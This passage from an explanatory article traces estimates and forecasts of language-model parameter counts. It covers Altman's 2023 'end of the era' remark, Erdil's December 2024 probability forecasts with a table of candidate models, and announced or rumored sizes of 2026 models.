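The third problem was confusing total parameters with active ones, which are those used on each token. Feldman's remark that models 1,000 times larger need over 1,000 times the compute is true of dense models trained on at least as much text, but sparse models can gain total parameters with little extra compute. Reports on BaGuaLu then treated a sparse model's total as if it continued the growth trend from GPT-3, a dense model. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer on each token.

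### Altman on the end of the size race

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Altman told an audience at MIT that "we're at the end of the era" of giant models and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways. According to Fortune (2023), he argued that developers should aim for fast-growing capability rather than a high parameter count, and that a smaller model, or several small models working together, would be better if it could do the job. The article adds that cost was probably also a motive, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million. Altman also compared the parameter race with the old competition over processor clock speeds, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

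His prediction held up well for about two years. OpenAI's next main model, GPT-4o, was probably several times smaller than GPT-4, and other companies' models improved without growing. Later gains came largely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which fits his phrase "other ways".

But the era of giant models did not end. OpenAI later released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Kimi K3 is larger than the leaked size of GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 probably is too. The comparison with clock speeds fits the record size for dense models, which has barely increased since PaLM, better than it fits total parameter counts. OpenAI had just stopped publishing its models' sizes when Altman spoke, so outsiders could not check whether it was following his advice.

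### Erdil's forecasts of December 2024

Erdil noted that parameter counts had grown about tenfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At that rate, a leading model would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024, but he estimated that the largest models in use had around 400 billion. He then made two forecasts, each with a probability.

His first forecast was an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025. The table lists the evidence for five candidates, taking GPT-4's size as 1.8 trillion parameters.

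| Model | Date | Evidence of size | Larger than GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | OpenAI called it its largest | Yes |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion, according to Musk | Yes, if he is right |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | About 2 trillion, according to Meta | Yes, but Meta never released it |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | No reliable estimate | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Built on GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis | Probably not |

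The forecast was probably wrong about GPT-5, the first model Erdil named, though it probably held for GPT-4.5, which he did not name. Whether "most" next-generation models are larger than GPT-4 depends on the sizes of Claude Opus 4, Google's models and GPT-4 itself, and on which models count as next-generation. If GPT-4 has about 600 billion parameters, as the factual-recall method estimates, even Kimi K2 is larger.

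The second forecast was a 60 percent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the first of these releases. Counting from February 2025, that period ends in early 2028. If Grok 3 had three trillion parameters, the forecast fails only if a frontier model passes 30 trillion by then. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with an upper bound of 15.1 trillion, so the forecast looks likely to hold. However, models would need to grow only 2.2 times per year to reach a tenfold increase in three years, slightly slower than open sparse models have recently grown from a lower starting point.

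Even a clear result would be weak evidence about whether 60 percent was the right probability, since a single event is consistent with almost any forecast short of certainty. Erdil's reasoning is easier to assess. He calculated that 2024 hardware could already serve a model with about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for around $3,000 per million output tokens. That price is 20 times what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer, since the 100-trillion-parameter model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person. He called this speculation, but the largest open models of 2026 and the central estimates for the leading closed ones fall within his range.

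### Claims about the models of 2026

xAI has announced the largest parameter counts of any developer for 2026, with planned training runs that include models of six trillion and ten trillion parameters. The six-trillion figure matches what Musk told investors about Grok 5. These announcements are better evidence than Feldman's claim about GPT-4, because they come from the company doing the training. But they are still plans, and a developer can train a very large model and then decide not to release it, as Meta did with Behemoth. By Musk's account, Grok 4.20, xAI's main model of early 2026, is a twelfth the size of the planned Grok 5.

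There is less evidence for the rumored sizes of GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and neither company has published a parameter count for its model. Around 10 trillion parameters is plausible for either, since that is within Li's interval for GPT-5.5. But the rumored 100-trillion figure for GPT-4 kept circulating for more than a year after OpenAI's chief executive denied it.
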